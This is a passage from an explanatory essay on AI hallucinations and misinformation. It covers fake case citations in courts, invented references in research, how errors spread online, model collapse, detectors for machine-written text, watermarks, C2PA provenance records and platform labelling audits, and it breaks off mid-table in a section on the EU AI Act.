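An invented case is especially hard to notice when the argument around it is sound. Frederick Ayinde took the London borough of Haringey to court over housing, and the council gave him accommodation after a judge ordered it to. His lawyers had cited five cases that didn't exist. One was "R (on the application of Ibrahim) v Waltham Forest LBC [2019] EWHC 1873 (Admin)", which has the correct format for a High Court judgment. *Judgment Daze* (Gould, 2025) quotes the ruling, in which Mr Justice Ritchie wrote that the ground this invented case supported "had substance to it". A reader who agreed with the argument would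 have had little reason to look up the case.

Ayinde's solicitors called the false references "minor citation errors" and "cosmetic errors", according to New Law Journal (2025). Ritchie strongly disagreed, ordered the legal team to pay the costs they had wasted and referred them to their regulators. He couldn't establish that AI was responsible.

The High Court returned to the problem of fake citations in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which two senior judges heard together with an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank that cited 18 fake cases. They decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers. But New Law Journal reported that June that they warned that courts could strike out a case over false material, and that heads of chambers and law firm partners must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure their staff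 understand their duties.

Penalties in the United States vary widely. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Another barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Fines don't cover all the harm. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, also quoted by AFP, pointed out that fake cases waste the other side's money and may damage the reputations of the judges named as their authors.

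Legal research tools that retrieve real documents still produce unfounded output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading tools of this kind.

### Invented references in research

Researchers have also published invented references, and the number has risen sharply. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for those they hadn't found.

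Even before ChatGPT, some references matched no database record because they contained misprints or cited unlisted works, so the researchers counted only the rise above that earlier level. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

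This method estimates how many references are fake but doesn't identify which ones. Something else could have caused part of the rise, but the rise was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which suggests that language models were a major cause. The estimate is probably low, because a reference counted as real if its title was real, even if its authors or journal were wrong.

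Many papers had a small number of invented references among mostly real ones, so a few careless authors aren't responsible for most of the invented references. This pattern would occur if authors accepted a chatbot's list without checking every entry. Papers with invented references had last authors who had published less than those of similar papers, 62% less on arXiv. The invented references tended to credit well-known researchers, whose names make a false entry look more credible.

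Peer review removed few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

Even specialists in language models publish invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. It found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 3.7% of papers had at least one.

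Counts from 2026 are smaller but show the same trend. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. The study also looked at recent papers from several venues, and one reference it found there had a real title and conference but listed entirely wrong authors.

An author can also copy an invented reference without using a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues warn that Google Scholar and reference managers may already contain such entries, so a false reference doesn't prove that its author used AI. Copying also makes these references harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented work that enough people have copied would pass their check. The junior barrister in the CPS case similarly copied a colleague's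 false citations into a new document.

### Cheap to invent, costly to check

A language model can quickly write a reference because references follow a strict pattern of names, title, journal, year and pages, but its limited storage may lead it to get the details wrong. The results can be poor when the model has no search tool. A study cited in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated.

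Checking references takes much longer. EMNLP's 2025 papers contained 177,818 of them. At two minutes each, looking them all up would take one person about 5,900 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. That would establish only whether the works exist. Someone would have to read at least part of each work to find out whether it supports the claims it is cited for.

Showing that a work doesn't exist is also harder than showing that it does, because a reviewer who can't find it must consider whether the title has a misprint, the journal isn't online or the work is in another language. Zhao and colleagues' first search did not find 4.9% of references, but most of those turned out either to be real or not to be academic works.

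### What automatic checks can do

Computers can do this searching easily, so automatic checks would certainly help, though they may not solve the problem. A simple search of court records should have exposed the five fake cases in Ayinde. It could also have helped the American lawyers described by Masnick (2026), who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for this purpose.

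Even checking that a work exists involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed fakes. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged references that looked like conference or arXiv papers but matched nothing in its databases. The researchers then checked the flagged papers by hand. The table shows what would happen if a conference investigated only papers with a certain number of flags.

| Flags needed | Papers to investigate | With an invented reference | Share of the 295 known cases caught |
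|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2,950 | 295 (10%) | 100% |
| 2 or more | 694 | 172 (25%) | 58% |
| 3 or more | 168 | 96 (57%) | 33% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) | 20% |

A conference that investigated every paper with a flag would wrongly suspect nine papers for each one it caught. If it investigated only papers with at least four flags, most of its suspicions would be right, but it would miss 80% of the known cases. Larger databases and better matching would reduce both false suspicions and missed cases.

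Agreement between models can also help identify real references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models and found that keeping only those on which at least three models agreed raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. This filter probably favours famous papers, because several models are more likely to name the same well-known work than the same obscure one, so it could remove many real references along with the fakes.

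The larger problem is that a cited work can exist without supporting the claim. If software rejects an invented reference, an author might replace it with a real paper that has a similar title and leave the unsupported sentence unchanged. The reference list would then pass the software's check, and readers would lose the clearest sign that the author had no source for the claim.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and cited real cases but attributed quotations to them that didn't exist. When he learned of the problem, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught the problem in either version. Searching the decisions for the quoted words would have caught it in the original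 but not in the correction, which no longer had any quotations to search for.

Software can also compare a claim with the full text of its source, as HalluHard's grading program does, but that program's verdicts differed from those of human checkers about 12% of the time. Papers at the three language conferences have about 42 references on average. If the program had the same error rate on those references, and each reference supported one claim, its verdict would differ from a careful reader's on about five references per paper.

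## How errors spread and return as sources

A conference has a finite number of reference lists, so it can check them all given enough time. On the open web, new claims keep appearing while people are still checking the old ones.

### When claims arrive faster than checks

Suppose plausible claims appear at a rate of a per day and people check b of them per day. If a is larger than b, the number of unchecked claims after t days is

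U(t) = U(0) + (a − b) × t

If a forum's members post 1,000 claims a day and its volunteers check 200, the backlog of unchecked claims grows by 800 a day and reaches 24,000 after 30 days. If chatbots help the members post twice as much and the volunteers still check 200, the backlog grows by 1,800 a day, which is more than twice as fast.

At the original rate of posting, software that checked 1,500 claims a day would shrink the backlog by 500 a day and clear it in 48 days, but it would make mistakes. Suppose 5% of the claims are false, and the software flags 80% of the false ones and 8% of the true ones for the volunteers. Of a day's 1,000 claims, it flags 40 false ones and 76 true ones, which the volunteers can handle, and lets 10 false ones through. Volunteers who checked 200 claims at random would have missed 40 of the 50 false ones, so the forum is much better off, but the 10 that remain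 now look as if somebody had approved them.

If posting then doubled and the forum bought faster software, the software would flag 232 claims a day. The volunteers can check only 200, so a new queue would grow by 32 a day.

This model leaves out readers. Most claims have very few readers, so a volunteer who checks the ten most popular claims may do more good than one who checks a hundred at random. A check helps only the people who see the claim afterwards, though late checks can still be useful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that the corrective notes users attach to posts on X considerably reduced engagement with false posts.

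### One model, many users

An unfounded claim can reach a large audience when one model gives it to many users, when people repost it, or when websites publish machine-written text in bulk.

The first way an error can spread does not require publication. In 2026 Full Fact asked several chatbots about an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly taken during the Artemis II moon mission. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini all answered that it was real. Someone who asked one of them and then checked with another would have become more confident in a false belief.

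If four advisers each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong about the picture, all four would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. Chatbots' errors probably aren't independent, because the models learn from similar text and may find the same posts when they search. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four people who investigated separately.

Search engines can pass errors on to people who never chose to use a chatbot. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information* describes false summaries that appeared when people searched for images from misleading videos. Some of the videos supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, or the Air India crash of June 2025.

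Fact-checkers can't easily monitor these errors, because each user sees the answer in private and may never post it. But a developer who learns of an error can correct it for all users at once, which nobody can do with a rumour.

### False news on Twitter

The best-known evidence on reposting predates chatbots. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows it. Six fact-checking organisations had investigated the stories in these cascades and agreed on which were true in 95% to 98% of cases.

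True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. They rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, whereas the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, and automated accounts sped up true and false stories equally, so neither popular accounts nor automated ones explained the difference.

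After adjusting for several characteristics of the original account, the researchers found that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted. A difference of this size can have a large effect on reach. Suppose each share leads to R further shares on average, where R is below 1. The average cascade then has

1/(1 − R) shares

If R is 0.5 for true stories, their cascades average 2 shares. If it is 70% higher for false stories, at 0.85, theirs average 6.7. (The 0.5 is invented.)

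An important limit of the study is that its sample included only fact-checked stories. Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so the true stories were disputed rumours that turned out to be right, and ordinary news was mostly absent. Measuring single cascades may also understate how far the truth spreads. True rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades, which happens when many people post the same story independently.

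*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) reports that Juul and Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that the size of the cascades largely explained the differences in their shape. A false story and a true one that each reach 1,000 people spread in much the same pattern. This doesn't contradict the finding that false stories reach more people, but it undermines the idea that they spread by some special mechanism. The 2022 study also analysed individual retweets with cascade size held fixed. False rumours still attracted more retweets, but their advantage shrank as the rumours aged.

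Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories were more novel than true ones and drew more surprise and disgust in replies, which may be why people shared them. These results may not apply to most hallucinations, because language models tend to produce what a reader would expect. People have little reason to repost an invented birthday or a slightly wrong drug dose, so such errors are more likely to spread through chatbots' answers and bulk publishing.

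### How much of the web is machine-written

Four recent studies estimate the share of web text that language models have written or edited. They rely on software that detects machine-written text, and this software makes mistakes.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers also use to train models. The sample covers all languages from January 2019 to August 2026. They used pages from before AI writing was common to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human text, and labelled examples to estimate how much machine-written text the detectors miss.

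*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive to sample newly published websites between August 2022 and May 2025. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, ran 55,400 English articles through three detectors.

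| Study | What it sampled | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, old and new | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
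| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

The best estimates for new English text therefore range from about a third to a half. Graphite counted only articles that were mostly machine-written, while the other studies also counted pages that people wrote and AI substantially edited. The 35% figure from Bestvater and colleagues covers only pages whose code includes a publication date. The Pew Research Center estimates that these pages make up 10% to 15% of the total.

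The estimates for all English pages, 33% and 10%, are far apart even though both groups used the same archive and the same main detector. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, which removed about 42% of the archive. If none of those pages contained AI text, including them would lower their estimate only from 33% to about 19%. Much of the remaining gap may come from how the groups set the detector's threshold and whether they corrected for AI text it missed.

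The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages is rising faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before that. If AI's share of new pages is constant at f, and sites replace a fraction r of their pages each year, the overall share s grows by

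r × (f − s)

per year. This growth should slow as s approaches f. One explanation for the acceleration is that AI text is still spreading in other kinds of pages, such as small companies' descriptions of their services, which Graphite didn't count.

AI text is much more common on some parts of the web than on others. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the sites of the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% in the least central group, which includes a Louisville dog-walking service. The share was about 6% on American government and university domains and nearly 30% on .com domains. Earlier studies reviewed in *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found even larger differences between platforms, with AI's share at roughly 40% on Medium and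 Quora but around 2.5% on Reddit.

A machine-written page may be perfectly accurate, as when a dog-walking service uses a chatbot to tidy up its opening hours. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false claims became more common in months when more new websites contained AI text, and they found no significant relationship. But this part of their study was small. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, which gives at most 250 articles over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. The study could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors.

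### The citation loop

Once a chatbot has cited a glossary's false expansion of PGGB, someone may copy the answer onto a second site. A reader who finds both pages will probably take the second as confirmation of the first, although both come from the same guess.

How far an error spreads through reposting depends on how many new pages each page with the error leads to. If every two pages lead on average to one new page, the original adds only one more page in the long run, but if each page leads to 1.2 new ones, the number keeps growing until something stops it. This rate would be difficult to measure, because people who copy a chatbot's answer often don't mention the chatbot.

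Fake news articles can return as sources in a model's answers, as Full Fact found when it asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. Gemini correctly answered that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about Khan's policies. The links it gave as evidence led to fake news articles of a kind that Full Fact often debunks.

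Full Fact doesn't say who or what wrote those articles. The case shows that a chatbot turned false pages into a cited answer, but not that those pages came from an earlier hallucination. A complete loop would be harder to document because the investigator would need both the first chatbot's answer and the page that copied it.

People are still part of this loop because somebody has to publish the answer. But Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect AI systems to gather, evaluate and publish information with little human involvement, and they warn that human review could become obsolete. An error could then pass from one system's output into another's sources without anyone reading it.

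### Before and after a fact check

Retrieval can spread corrections as well as errors. From February 2026, Full Fact reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. Full Fact reported the results that August.

In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Most of the errors concern pictures or videos, such as a fake photograph of an aircraft window that ChatGPT, Grok and a Gemini model all classified as real.

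After the articles were published, many answers improved, and some corrected answers cited Full Fact's work. Five of the six later errors had persisted from before. For instance, one Gemini model kept claiming that genuine footage of a market fire in 2020 was AI-generated. The sixth was new. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but now claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

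The drop from 33 to six doesn't measure how much fact checks help. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate. It also had no comparison group of claims without a published fact check. Its own earlier tests had shown that chatbots' answers can change from day to day for no apparent reason. The answers that cited its articles are better evidence that the articles made a difference.

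Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, by which time the models could have found the fact checks. The test is therefore weak evidence of how Gemini handles a rumour that nobody has investigated yet. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer channel, and added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

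Chatbots did better with older falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. These falsehoods were deliberate, but a chatbot finds them the same way it finds a copied hallucination. Together, the two tests suggest that the loop is most dangerous before a correction exists, and few people will ever write one about something as obscure as PGGB.

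### Model collapse

Machine-written pages can also affect later models through training. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts mentions a rare disease, and a developer trains a new model on 1,000 texts generated by an old one. Even if the old model mentions the disease at exactly the right rate, the chance that none of the 1,000 texts does so is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the disease drops out, later models trained only on this chain of output can't recover it.

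Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described this loss in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the text stopped making sense. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church-building had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round.

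Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected so far. In a simple statistical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times the original after ten. With accumulation, the error after n generations is at most

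1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. That is about 1.55 after ten generations and never more than about 1.64, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Experiments with small language models and image generators also showed that accumulation prevented collapse.

Preventing collapse doesn't prevent all harm. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues showed for a related statistical model that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from improving the results. Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of the term in the research and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions.

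By 2026 the question had become more practical because so much new text was machine-written. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites with AI text resembled each other in meaning more than other websites did, with an average similarity score a third higher. Such narrowing could make later models less varied. The researchers leave open whether the damage requires a model to learn from its own output or can also build up across many different models.

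The argument that generated text will add to human writing instead of replacing it seems strong for older knowledge, since Common Crawl alone has archives going back to 2008. It is weaker for events after 2022, because developers have no large body of text about them that predates chatbots. Developers can still filter what they collect and give more weight to reliable sites, so a total collapse looks unlikely.

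None of this prevents a model from learning a particular false statement, such as the glossary's wrong expansion of PGGB, while its general quality stays the same or improves.

### Whether the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people exaggerate the danger generative AI poses to public information. They addressed three fears about misinformation of all kinds, including deliberate falsehoods.

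Simon and colleagues argued, in response to widespread fears that AI will produce more misinformation, that the web already holds far more of it than anyone reads. Most people see little of it, and a small group who distrust mainstream sources or hold strong political views seek out most of what is read. Suppose someone has time for 50 articles a week and chooses 49 from newspapers they trust. If unreliable websites publish ten times as much, this person still reads 50 articles, and the extra pages mostly compete with each other for the one remaining slot.

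The second fear is that AI will make falsehoods more convincing. But people could already doctor photographs and imitate a newspaper's style, and many didn't bother, because their audience accepted cruder work. Reliable publishers can also use AI to improve their own output. The third fear is that AI will tailor messages to each person. Simon and colleagues answered that targeted political messages have had small effects in most studies, and that their senders still have to get people's attention.

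In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay applied the argument to elections. They concluded that AI affected the 2024 elections much less than many had predicted, partly because changing large numbers of votes is hard with any tool.

Much of the evidence since 2025 supports their view of supply. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a forecast, attributed to a 2022 Europol report, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The actual share is far lower, and AI text is rarest on the sites with the most links. The top group in the study by Visokay and colleagues had about 4% of the pages over the whole period but 30% of the PageRank, an estimate of how often someone clicking links at random would land there. Graphite reports from a separate study that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers. Graphite sells advice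 on search rankings, so it has an interest in the subject, but its finding fits the other evidence.

In October 2026, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reported that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checked. Such content now takes up a lot of fact-checkers' time, but people aren't necessarily seeing more falsehoods in total, because AI fakes may have replaced old photographs that had misleading captions.

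The argument about persuasion has held up less well. Hackenburg and colleagues showed in experiments that developers can make chatbots more persuasive about politics, though this also made them less accurate. But their participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, so the results don't show that a campaign could get voters to do the same.

The demand argument also fits hallucinations poorly. It explains why people who don't want conspiracy theories rarely read them, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose wants a correct answer and may still get a wrong one. The lawyers in the Ayinde case did not want fake judgments. Popular chatbots also don't have to compete for attention, since around half of American adults already use one and 24% do so daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues.

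Chatbots could also make a page's influence depend less on its popularity. If a page with five visitors a year is the only one that answers a particular question, a chatbot may retrieve it for everyone who asks.

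## Establishing where content came from

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer drawn from an obscure web page usually can't tell who wrote the page, what evidence the writer had, or whether anyone checked it. If they don't know the author, they have nobody to ask or hold responsible, and they can't tell whether two pages that agree are independent or copied the same chatbot. They can't test the claim without seeing the evidence, and they may assume that an editor has read the page.

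A record of who made something is different from a record of what supports it. In the Ayinde case, everyone knew which lawyers had submitted the argument, but five of the cases they cited didn't exist. An anonymous leaflet, by contrast, may cite clinical trials that any doctor can look up. Most available tools record only who or what made the content, probably because software can do that more easily than it can judge a claim.

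### How well people recognise machine-made content

Most people are bad at recognising machine-made content, though this would be the simplest way to establish where content came from. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and extracted 34 estimates of people's accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Type of content | Estimates | Clearly better than guessing |
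|---|---|---|
| Voices | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 7 | 3 |
| Text | 24 | 2 |

The table somewhat understates readers' accuracy. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of people in each study, not the number of judgements, so results from small studies could hardly count as clearly better than guessing. For example, two people who assessed application statements for a physical therapy course recognised 97% and 99% of the machine-written ones, but the result did not count because there were only two of them. Larger studies had mixed results. In one, 576 Hungarian readers identified the author of a story correctly 66% of the time. In another, 565 Americans who had to tell bots from people on social media did no better than chance.

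People are better at detecting machine-generated content when they already suspect it. In a small experiment with 21 women, accuracy was 85% when participants knew they might be chatting with a machine, and 52% when they didn't. Hardly anyone gets such a warning on the open web. Detection also depends on the tool that made the content. In another study, people recognised 63.7% of AI-generated images overall, but only 29% of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev.

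Practice seems to improve detection more than instruction does. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%. It also cites a study in which people who used language models daily for writing recognised machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Many others may overestimate their skill, and *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests this is because people remember the fakes they caught and seldom learn about the ones that fooled them.

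Recognising that a machine wrote a text doesn't necessarily help a reader find its errors, because someone who correctly identifies the machine's style still doesn't know which sentences are false. Judgements of authorship and legitimacy are therefore worth keeping separate. In the news experiment by Loth and colleagues, which used old models, average ratings of both did not differ significantly between human and machine-written items.

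### Detectors and false accusations

Software is much better than most people at recognising machine-written text. A typical detector is a classifier trained on examples of human and machine writing. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of human texts it flags. A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that a machine wrote this essay. That also depends on the base rate, π, the share of all the essays that are machine-written:

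P(machine-written | flagged) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Even a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate can wrongly flag many essays when few are machine-written. If 500 of 10,000 essays (5%) were machine-written, it would flag 475 of them, along with 190 of the 9,500 human essays. A teacher who punished students for all 665 flagged essays would be wrong about 29% of them.

The table shows how the answer changes with the base rate and the detector.

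| Share machine-written | s = 95%, f = 2% | s = 97%, f = 0.5% | s = 97%, f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19% | 49% | 98% |
| 5% | 71% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 35% | 96% | 99% | 99.98% |

The last column uses current test results from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which tested detectors and general-purpose models on 36,427 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which received only a written prompt, each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in English as machine-written, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the main finding, that general-purpose models now match its product, does not favor the company.

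These false alarm rates may not hold everywhere. One mistake in 9,687 texts could occur even if the true rate were several times higher, and the texts were all in English. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human. Some of those may have been machine-written, but if they were all mistakes, the middle column of the table would be the better guide. At a university where students write 100,000 essays a year without AI, a rate of 0.01% means ten false accusations and 0.5% means 500.

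Mixed authorship is harder to detect. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the text, the best detection models recognised the machine's part in only 77% to 81% of cases. Some of this gap comes from how AI writing is defined. The benchmark counted any text that had passed through a language model as machine prose, even though its lightest edits changed a median of just 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. A detector can't settle whether a school should let students use AI to correct their grammar.

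Detection has improved quickly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. When the eventual winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize was accused of using AI, the magazine *Granta* asked Claude about the story and was widely mocked. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* asked only a few months too early. But a chatbot's opinion is a poor basis for an accusation unless somebody has measured how often that chatbot mistakes human writing for AI writing.

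A tool that could establish the origin of every text would also expose people who have good reasons to be anonymous, such as reviewers and whistleblowers. From the text alone, Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. It was most accurate for people whose writing it had probably seen often in training.

### Watermarks in text

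A developer can mark text while the model is writing it, rather than guess its origin later. In one simple design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to pick out part of the vocabulary as a favoured list, then makes those words slightly more likely to come next. The list changes at every step, so a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many words came from them.

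Let T be the number of words in the text, g the number that came from the favoured lists, and γ the share expected in text without the watermark. The test is

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The numerator is the number of favoured words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. If each list contains half the probable words, γ is 0.5, and a 200-word text without the watermark should have about 100 favoured words. If it has 130, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 50,000 texts.

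The false alarm rate of an ordinary detector has to be measured on human writing, which may not resemble the text being checked. With a watermark, the rate can largely be calculated, though repeated phrases can make the calculation inaccurate because their words are not independent.

A watermark is much harder to detect in a short text. A 40-word text with 26 favoured words has the same 65% share as the longer text, but its z is only 1.9, and about 4% of texts without a watermark would score at least as high. Editing also weakens the signal, because rewriting a passage replaces favoured words with others. The signal is also weak where only one word will do, as in a quotation or a date.

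Google's watermark, SynthID, covers images, audio and video as well as text. Its text version also uses a secret key to influence which tokens the model picks, though its scoring is more complex than a simple count. It has the same general weaknesses with short or heavily edited passages. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on its transparency tools.

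If a watermark detector finds nothing, the text may have come from a person or from a model whose developer uses a different watermark or none. Many hallucinations are also much too short to watermark, such as the four-word phrase "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth".

### Signed records from camera to screen

Photographs and videos can carry a more detailed history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes technology companies, publishes an open standard for attaching signed records to media files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to support the standard.

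When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports a provenance standard, the camera attaches a record, called a manifest, to the file. The manifest can include when, where and with what device the picture was taken. The camera calculates a digital fingerprint of the image and signs the record with a cryptographic key, and a certificate links that key to the signer. If the photographer then crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds the crop to the history and signs again. A website or browser can later check the signatures and show readers the history. An AI image generator can attach the same kind of record, with a statement that the picture is synthetic.

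If someone alters the signed record, the signature no longer matches. But according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard's only security claims are that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. These claims don't cover changes to the parts that the record excludes.

The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot of the flood picture is a new file without the record, and most upload systems strip it from the original. A missing record is not evidence that a picture is fake. Nearly all photographs taken before 2023 lack one, as do pictures from most cameras since.

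Watermarks and signed records can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark carries less information than a signed record but may survive a screenshot, and can then be used to find a fuller record stored elsewhere. If the watermark and the record contradict each other, an investigator has a specific reason to look further.

### How often platforms show the label

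A record of where content came from helps readers only if the platform keeps it, reads it and displays it. In March 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms do all three. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content.

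| Platform | AI-made posts labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, when all five repeatedly failed to label the test posts. The posts in the newer audit came from well-known tools, and nobody had tried to hide their origin, so the test was close to the easiest they could face. The audit doesn't show how often the platforms wrongly label real photographs.

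Some failures began before the upload. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its AI tool didn't seem to be adding C2PA records. It used an older kind of label from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news organisations. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognised some images with this label, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't, apparently because they never checked the field containing it.

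Such gaps make an unlabelled post hard to interpret. If half the posts in a feed were AI-made and the platform never labelled a real one by mistake, an unlabelled post would have about a 25% chance of being AI-made at LinkedIn's labelling rate. At Instagram's rate the chance would be about 46%, so assuming that an unlabelled post was authentic would be only slightly more reliable than guessing.

### The EU's marking rules

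Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires generated content to be marked. It places duties on providers, who offer AI systems under their own name, and on deployers, who use such systems professionally. The table summarises the duties that concern chatbots and generated content, based on the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
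|---|---|---|
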